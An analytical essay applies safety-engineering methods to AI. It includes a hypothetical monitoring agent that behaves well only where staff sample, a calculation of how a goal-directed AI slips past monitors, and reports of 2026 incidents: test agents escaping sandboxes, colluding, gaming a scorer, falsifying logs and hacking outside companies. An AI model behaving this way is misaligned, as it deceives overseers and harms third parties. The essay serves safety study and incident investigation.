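### An example: AI agents that monitor chats

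Barrett and colleagues tested their list on a hypothetical case in which an intelligence agency gets access to the chats of people it suspects of planning terrorism. An AI agent reads the messages and flags any bomb plot to a human intelligence officer.

The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a bomb threat that nobody has identified. The controllers are the staff who oversee the agent. They get feedback by reading samples of flagged and unflagged chats and by comparing the agent's flags with threats they learn about from other sources. They can retrain the agent, change its instructions, add or remove suspicious terms, or take it out of service.

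The four types of unsafe control action look like this:

- The controllers leave a failing agent in service.
- They update an agent that was working well and introduce new errors.
- They withdraw a failing agent too late.
- They put a withdrawn agent back into service while it is still unsafe.

In one scenario for the first of these, the agent has information about how the staff choose their samples. It follows its instructions in the chats the staff are likely to read and ignores them elsewhere. The samples look good, so the staff leave the agent in service, and it fails to flag a real plot.

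Staff could remedy this by choosing the samples at random and hiding the choice from the agent, but they would need very large samples to find rare plots. If one unflagged chat in 1,000 contained a plot, staff who read 3,000 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one in a million did, they would need to read about 3 million for the same chance. Plots are rare, so the second kind of feedback, from sources outside the agent's reach, matters more than the samples. In another version of the scenario, the agent alters the chats themselves, and the staff would need original copies from the messaging company to notice.

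Other scenarios involve no deception. Suspects may adopt new code words while an update waits for approval. An agent trained to value privacy may not flag chats that would identify someone. Staff may also tell the agent to flag every use of a certain word, and the agent may disobey because the false alarms would overwhelm the officers. If the staff then force it to comply, they make a missed plot more likely.

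The example also shows how much the constraints depend on the losses chosen in step 1. Barrett and colleagues list only one loss, and people whom the agent wrongly flags appear in one line of a table. If "an innocent person comes under suspicion" were also a loss, the analysis would produce different constraints.

The study covered one simple loop, and only during operation. It left out managers, regulators, groups of interacting agents and AI systems that improve themselves. It did not compare STPA with other methods, and the paper states that no method can guarantee that every hazard will be found. There can be no evidence yet on whether the paper's method would work for an AI far more capable than people.

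They found the framework straightforward to apply, but they had designed both the framework and the test. A 2025 study by Simon Mylius, which they cite, provides somewhat better evidence. Mylius applied STPA to a coding agent that might plant security holes in its employer's software, and found that the method could identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

### Are AI laboratories drifting towards an accident?

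Research on organisations can help account for the managers and regulators whom Barrett and colleagues left out. In an early proposal of this kind, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) argued that people should use AI in dangerous work only where the surrounding organisation can become highly reliable, like the aircraft carriers that the Berkeley group studied.

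Dietterich's example was face recognition. In 15 deployments by the South Wales police, the system correctly identified 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alerts were wrong. Staff with time to check each alert could handle this error rate, but an officer wearing a camera in an armed confrontation could not. He also wanted AI systems to watch their human teams for overconfidence and to have the power to halt operations. That might stop a launch like Challenger's, but it would also give the AI authority over the people who supervise it.

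Barkett and colleagues make the stronger claim that all four mechanisms behind the normalisation of deviance are already at work in the leading AI laboratories. The evidence is different for each part of the claim.

They say that production pressure from competition between companies, and between the United States and China, has reversed the burden of proof for new releases, so that objectors must show a release is unsafe, as engineers had to at NASA on the eve of the Challenger launch. It is easy to believe that competition is intense, but whether the burden of proof has reversed depends on how companies make decisions internally. They cite a 2016 model of an AI race, a 2014 book, a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of racing and a 2025 proposal for cooperation between laboratories. Records of what evidence managers demanded before particular releases would be much more convincing.

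*False assurance from past success.* They say that each generation of AI that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. This is plausible, but their source dates from 2021, before most of the generations in question. They also cite OpenAI's report on the agents that broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. That incident shows that tests can themselves be dangerous, but not that earlier successes had made anyone careless.

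The best evidence on structural secrecy in AI laboratories is first-hand. Several safety researchers have left laboratories since 2024, and some said publicly that their employers put products ahead of safety. Their accounts are evidence, although people who resign are not a representative sample of staff. But a complaint that leaders put products first suggests that those leaders knew about the risk and chose to accept it, which is closer to Vaughan's "amoral calculator" than to structural secrecy.

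*Weakened outside oversight.* This part has the most support, because the laboratories' published policies show that the laboratories themselves set the safety standards, run the tests and decide what to do about the results. Barkett and colleagues compare this with Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX. The comparison is useful but imperfect. The FAA delegated powers it had long held, whereas AI laboratories never had a regulator that strong, so outside oversight of them was weak from the start.

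Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence is "consistent with" normalisation but does not prove it. They acknowledge that AI laboratories discuss their own risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did, but they doubt that awareness is enough.

The proposal is to check what prompted each change in a laboratory's safety policy and to code the wording of successive versions. Looser language would point to normalisation, while thresholds that the laboratories had "qualified or strengthened" would point to learning. This test is unreliable as it stands, because a qualified threshold may also be a looser one. It would also be hard to infer from the timing of a change what prompted it, because when a rival releases a powerful model, a laboratory faces more competition and learns something about safety at the same time.

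### Forecasts for AI that does not exist yet

Some researchers have applied accident analysis methods to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical government-owned AGI called MILTON that manages the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. MILTON controls driverless cars, road signs and surveillance systems, and a team of technicians monitors it.

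The researchers designed MILTON in three online workshops, based partly on a STAMP model of Australia's existing road system. Six of them then spent two days drawing three networks: the tasks, the people and machines that perform them, and the information they share. To find risks, they took each link between two tasks, or between two people or machines, and asked what would happen if information did not get through. For example, MILTON might lose contact with its driverless cars.

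They identified 363 risks to the system's stated goals of safety, efficiency, sustainability and economic performance. They also found risks beyond those goals, including that MILTON might remove itself from human control or act to preserve itself.

A more detailed network would have more links to break, so the figure of 363 does not measure danger. The same people imagined both the system and its failures, and nobody can check their forecasts against a real MILTON. The exercise is more useful for finding questions that engineers might otherwise forget, such as who would tell the public if the system failed. An analyst who uses the method should also ask what would happen if the links carried false information, because a deceptive system might leave every link working.

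Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) did a similar exercise in *When tomorrow comes* for an uncrewed combat aircraft flown by an AGI. They sorted the risks into five categories: poor performance, goals that do not match people's, superhuman intelligence, excessive control and the weakening of human abilities. They thought existing defence procedures could handle most of the risks from poor performance, but that conventional safety management had never dealt with mismatched goals or superhuman intelligence.

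### Is AI safety ordinary system safety?

Kroll and colleagues argue that the lessons of past disasters apply to AI and that it does not need a new kind of safety science. In their view, many people wrongly treat AI as an alien technology. They reject questions about risk "from AI" as such, especially when these distract from how harm arises in real systems of people, companies and machines.

A system built from safe components can still be unsafe, so a model that scores well on tests of bias or honesty can still do harm in use. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) illustrates this with software that predicts crime. Biased policing leads to more arrests in neighbourhoods that are already heavily policed, and those arrests become data for retraining the model. Correcting the model's output does not break this loop.

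Systems without AI can also behave strangely. On one space shuttle mission, a cracked diode began to act as a capacitor, and the control computers interpreted readings from the same sensor differently. Such surprises show that engineers did not fully understand a system, not that it had acquired new powers.

Large internet companies already keep complex, constantly changing software running reliably, partly by setting an *error budget*, an agreed limit on failures. When a service exceeds that limit, managers delay new features. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time, for example, can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month.

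Most of this is right, and it is a useful corrective for people who study only the model. An AI with a harmful goal can do little damage unless somebody has given it access to something important. Granting that access is an organisational decision, like Boeing's decision to let MCAS move the stabiliser. The argument for error budgets is weaker. Error budgets work because outages are common, measurable and reversible, so managers can learn from one month's failures before the next month. Kroll and colleagues themselves note that an error budget tolerates some failure, whereas safety engineering tries to avoid defined losses altogether.

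Others think that the assumptions of accident analysis don't hold for a capable system pursuing its own aims. Williams and Yampolskiy drew on both views in 2021. They rated existing AI systems on Perrow's complexity and coupling, and on four factors that affect whether operators can step in: delay, visibility, attention and the ability to correct a fault. But they also quoted an earlier paper's claim that safety failures in AGI would be "fundamentally different".

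The assumption most at risk is that failures are indifferent to the safeguards. Suppose that three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, independently of one another. A system that errs at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful action past all three. Now suppose that a system wants to do harm, has 1,000 different ways of doing it, and can predict what each monitor will miss. The chance that at least one way gets past all three is:

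1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If there is such a way, the system will use it. The calculation that made the monitors look adequate no longer applies, even though the monitors are no worse than before.

Defenders of ordinary system safety can reply that people deceive their supervisors too. Security engineers plan for spies and dishonest employees, and Barrett and colleagues note that analysts have used STPA on organisations in which a chief executive directs thousands of people who collectively know far more than the executive does. But they add that an AI might deceive much faster and on a much larger scale than a person could. Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to assume that the people running a system acted in good faith. This is a good rule for judging pilots and control-room crews, but there is no reason to apply it to a model whose goals nobody has verified.

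The two sides agree more on method than their language suggests. Kroll and colleagues recommend STAMP, but list as open questions whether it will work for AI and whether it needs changes for systems that learn from examples. Barrett's table shows that STPA can at least describe an AI with goals of its own. The disagreement is over whether to take that possibility seriously before there is firm evidence of it. Analysts should, because checking for it adds fairly little work to an STPA, and because a safeguard that depends on the AI's cooperation may look sound but fail when it is needed.

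Applying the method to an advanced AI system means asking whether the AI could influence each sensor, log, monitor and off switch. An AI that can influence several of them is a common cause of failure. If it could influence all of them, there may be no effective control structure to draw. Barrett and colleagues think the analysis would still have been worth doing in that case, because it would show the designers that they should not build the system.

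## Analysing the AI accidents of 2026

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack, and nobody had told them to attack anything outside the test. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Three researchers from the non-profit groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent account on the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

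### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to build a working attack on a target program using one particular weakness. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public with safeguards in place.

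All the agents could reach one shared server, which supplied them with software packages. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on it and used it to get onto the internet. In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the server, and so much activity followed that it stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, built a replacement without the flaws it had found, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

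By the next day, the agents had found another way to leave notes and another way out. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In the last three days of that period, they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

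The loss was the theft of private data and the takeover of another company's computers. The hazard was a large group of skilled hacking agents, with their safeguards off, that could reach the internet.

### Sorting the causes

Hardware played no reported part. OpenAI says that "infrastructure instabilities" made some training tasks unsolvable, but it doesn't say whether faulty equipment caused any of these instabilities.

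The agents' behaviour began with impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. When an agent could not pass a task honestly, it looked for another way to pass. Training had sometimes rewarded the research model for doing this, and OpenAI found that the model probed its surroundings more often over the course of one training run.

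The two reports differ over why the agents chose Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, and Fortune (2026) gave a similar explanation in its coverage of Hugging Face's post-mortem. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The second explanation fits better. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could produce the codes that counted as correct answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also read their records to check how they had got the codes. A stolen answer key would not have solved that problem, so hiding the answers more carefully might have achieved little. Removing the impossible tasks would have helped under either explanation.

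The scoring also gave agents little reason to be honest. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting, cites an analysis by Brad Knox of the University of Texas and two co-authors. An agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or the scorer caught it cheating, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat.

The package server was a common cause of failure in the test infrastructure. OpenAI wanted to keep the agents off the internet and, separately, to keep them apart from each other. Both protections depended on the agents using that server only as intended, so both failed when the agents misused it.

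OpenAI had software that read the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but used it mainly on its own staff's coding work, which left monitoring weak where it was most needed. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI made the claim after studying what the monitor needed to find. Separate activity on OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert that led to the discovery on 19 July.

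Company decisions connect these causes:

| Decision | Date | What would probably have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Run a test with impossible tasks, and let some agents work on them for days | Before July | Far fewer agents would have looked for ways to cheat |
| Give many agents the same login to the package server | By May | Perhaps little change. OpenAI removed the login in early July, and agents were leaving notes again within days |
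| Let the test continue after the first security alert | 27 June | The agents would have lost their administrator access sooner, but OpenAI might still have restarted the test later |
| Restart the test after rebuilding the server | 7 July | The break-in would not have happened that week |
| Leave the reasoning of agents in research tests largely unmonitored | Until after the break-in | An alarm on about 9 or 10 July, if OpenAI is right about its monitor |

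The restart is the clearest organisational cause. Before it, responders had found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that agents had taken over the server. OpenAI fixed the flaws those agents had used, but the next agents had the same training, the same kind of impossible task and a similar server to explore. AECL made a comparable mistake with the Therac-25 when it redesigned a switch but did not change the software.

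### Whether OpenAI's staff could have stopped it

The operator at Tempe had seconds to react, while OpenAI's staff had two weeks between the first security alert and the first break-in. They had a warning and were able to stop ExploitGym, as they did on 20 July. OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests "quickly and conclusively", which suggests that the old ones were slow.

OpenAI's teams lacked a shared understanding of the signal. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders on another team worked out that agents were using the server as a message board. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or grasp its significance. This is better evidence of structural secrecy than the resignations that Barkett and colleagues cite, because it shows who had the information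 and who needed it.

Authority to stop the test is harder to judge. The on-call staff advised on 27 June that nobody needed to stop it, but OpenAI has not said who could have overruled them. Its new response plan will "clarify decision rights" for pausing work, so those rights may have been unclear before.

There was much less time to intervene after the attack began. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several. OpenAI's next relevant alert came eight days after the first break-in. A person watching for the attack would have needed to act overnight, so the realistic chance to stop it was before 11 July.

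### The tests run by Irregular

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also broken into real organisations during tests. According to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, involving six runs.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had orders to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and it got into the real company's database. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 other systems and broke into a company's application.

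The machines were connected to the internet, so those models did not have to break out of anything, although their instructions stated that the machines were offline. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Anthropic attributed this to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, an Israeli firm that runs hacking tests for AI companies.

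In STAMP terms, Claude started with a false process model that its testers had given it. It then received feedback that should have corrected that process model. In all four Opus runs, the model encountered evidence that the company was real but carried on. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and concluded that it was not, partly because the computer's clock showed the year as 2026, which Mythos 5 took as a sign of a staged environment.

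Other companies had similar cases. Meta said on 5 August that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let one of its models onto the internet, where it exploited a weakness in an outside service (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* describes how an OpenAI model broke into a website with the same name as a fictional target. Google disclosed its case last. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular had told all four companies in late July and considered the breaches a single issue.

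Irregular's settings were therefore a common cause of failure at four companies that appeared to be testing their models separately. Any of the four could have found the problem by checking whether a test machine could load an outside website.

Irregular had no reported part in the Hugging Face break-in, which happened on OpenAI's own systems and involved previously unknown software flaws. But in both sets of cases, the companies gave very capable models hacking tasks and relied heavily on network boundaries to confine them. Irregular also sometimes deliberately sets impossible tasks to see which techniques a model tries.

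People disagree about how much to blame the models in the Irregular cases. AzerNEWS's *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches* reports the view of the US publication Effort that Anthropic and Irregular bear all the responsibility. Effort points out that the hacking stopped once engineers told the models not to attack real systems. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, accepts that his firm made an error but says the models then made things worse by acting unexpectedly.

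Effort is right that the open connection was necessary, and that people were responsible for it. But the Opus break-ins would also not have happened if the model had stopped when it saw evidence that the company was real, so the analysis should include the model's behaviour too. It is encouraging that a plain instruction worked, though this approach failed at OpenAI. ExploitGym's instructions told agents to use only the intended weakness and warned that they would fail if they did anything else, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round the restriction.

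### What the companies changed and paused

OpenAI stopped working with the research model and its derivatives in late July and locked the model away. It also removed the package server from its research environment. It now requires high-risk model code to run inside virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. These measures should help regardless of the agents' motive.

OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of written reasoning to all work in which a model can use tools. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This may be the most important organisational change, because it reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, a suspicious test could continue unless somebody saw a reason to stop it.

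The monitoring depends on accurate records, and the reports seem to disagree about whether agents tampered with them. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. In about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, Wijk and colleagues found small parts that agents had falsified, mostly as experiments. The two statements may refer to different logs. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, so a monitor that read it would probably have worked in July, but a later model might take more care to disguise it.

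OpenAI's early experiments suggest that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. But tens of thousands of agents took part in July, and one that finds a way in can share it with the rest.

Later events suggest the problem was not solved. According to Financiarul, OpenAI dropped the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of September over security problems and announced a pause in training its most advanced systems. The article reports more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading laboratories left their test environments and attacked outside organisations, including US government websites.

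Irregular published a post-mortem on 14 August and said it was preparing guidance on containment. It did not say how many times its tests had ended in an attack on a real system.

### How good the evidence is

The evidence that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face is strong because it comes from separate investigations by the two companies. OpenAI found stolen login details among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its records.

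The independent investigators had unusually good access to the agents' conversations. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' private reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spent six days at OpenAI and interviewed nine of its researchers. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

The researchers needed a model's help to read the transcripts because many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. The counts of messages and agents are probably sound, since the researchers could check samples by hand, but their account of the agents' goals deserves more caution.

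Nobody outside OpenAI could try to reproduce the main model's behaviour, because OpenAI had sensibly blocked access to it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either.

The investigation's larger gap is in its coverage of OpenAI itself. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and the design of the test. They excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards were effective, and how well OpenAI had investigated. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text, although the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, so it included the first security alert but not the agents' behaviour in May. Almost all the data the investigators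 reviewed came from 7 July or later, after the restart.

OpenAI's own report does cover the warnings before the restart, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew its account of them from there. But it names no decision-maker and gives no reasons. An investigator using the method for Dhahran or the 737 MAX would want to know:

- Who approved the restart on 7 July, and what evidence did they ask for?
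- Did the on-call staff on 27 June know that agents had reached the internet in May?
- Did anyone want the test results by a certain date?
- Who knew that many of the tasks were probably impossible, and when?

An analyst can show that information failed to reach the right people but cannot yet say whether production pressure played a part. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also found that OpenAI's report left wider questions about governance unanswered.

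The way people classify an incident influences which questions they ask about it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem and later as a result of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The first view leads to better barriers and the second to better training, but neither would lead anyone to ask about the restart.

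A lawsuit may produce some of the missing answers, because a court can order a company to hand over internal messages. In autumn 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. His office argues that the attack was foreseeable because the company knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report based on NBC News, adds that OpenAI allegedly admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, and had made only 27 of these cases public. No court has ruled on these allegations.

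### Counting and reporting AI incidents

The figures of 27, 80 and 100 incidents may all be correct, since nobody has settled what counts as one incident. Irregular describes a single issue at four companies. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the firm of using ambiguous language that made several break-ins sound like one.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a July review by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), lists this as an open question and reports that laws and databases also disagree about whether a near miss counts as an incident. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which it defines mainly by harm that has already happened, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in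 a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to bring it out. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition.

It is therefore unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would have triggered a duty to report under any of the three. Nobody was hurt. The agents tried to deceive an automatic scorer, but lawyers could argue over whether that counts as deceiving OpenAI, and whether a hacking test is designed to bring out deception.

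Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely used system for collecting near misses in AI. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission six weeks before the break-in. In aviation, an employee who noticed a comparable near miss could have sent a confidential report to NASA. The review cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38% of the incidents. Similarly, the victim of the July break-in announced it before OpenAI's monitors led anyone to it.

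*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), published in September, collects public reports about AI agents. Kumar and colleagues gathered 602 candidate reports and merged duplicates to get 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. In 92 records, an agent failed without any attacker provoking it, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. In one, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database in 2025 after repeated instructions to change nothing. Kumar and colleagues also examined InjecAgent, a popular set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test involved an attacker. A company that relied on such tests would miss failures like OpenAI's.

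The registry can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many ran without trouble. Among its records of generative AI systems that took some action, 54% of those about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% for assistants. Kumar and colleagues warn against concluding from this that autonomy makes agents seven times as dangerous. Many of the records about assistants come from researchers who demonstrated a weakness without hurting anyone, while more of those about autonomous systems describe accidents in use. The records also concentrate on the agent, its tools and its safeguards, so they reveal little about how often a company ignored a warning.

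### The comparison with aviation

Australian investigators took three years to investigate the Qantas flight that pitched down in 2008. The independent report on Hugging Face appeared four weeks after the investigators and OpenAI agreed on its scope. According to The Decoder, METR itself thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and should trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies would work.

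The difference in time is easier to remove than the difference in independence. Boeing could not choose the Indonesian investigators' questions or delete passages from their report. Barkett and colleagues want AI accidents to be investigated by a body modelled on the NTSB, which is independent of both the regulator and the industry and publishes its findings in full.

Aviation investigators are less independent than this ideal suggests. They rely on manufacturers for technical tests, as they did with Airbus after the JetBlue flight, and the Ethiopian bureau had reason to protect the country's national airline. But when the Ethiopian report was weak, American and French investigators who had taken part in the investigation could publish their objections, whereas no second team had a right to examine OpenAI's records.

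Someone investigating an AI accident would also face problems that a crash investigator does not, because a full account of how the agents got out could help others repeat the attack, and details of training are trade secrets. These are good reasons to keep parts of a report confidential, but not to let the company choose which parts.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests ways to get better data without a new investigating body: compulsory disclosure of severe incidents, an anonymous reporting system like NASA's, and structured forensic reports that insurers would request before settling large claims. Many of the contributors work for insurers, who would benefit from the data, but the proposals are sensible. However, the insurers' reports could miss accidents inside a laboratory's own research, which may never lead to a claim.

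Compulsory disclosure would also need a rule about preserving evidence. Crash investigators can keep a damaged part and test it again years later. OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to its research model, but a regulator could require a company to preserve such a model so that outside investigators can run it on isolated machines.
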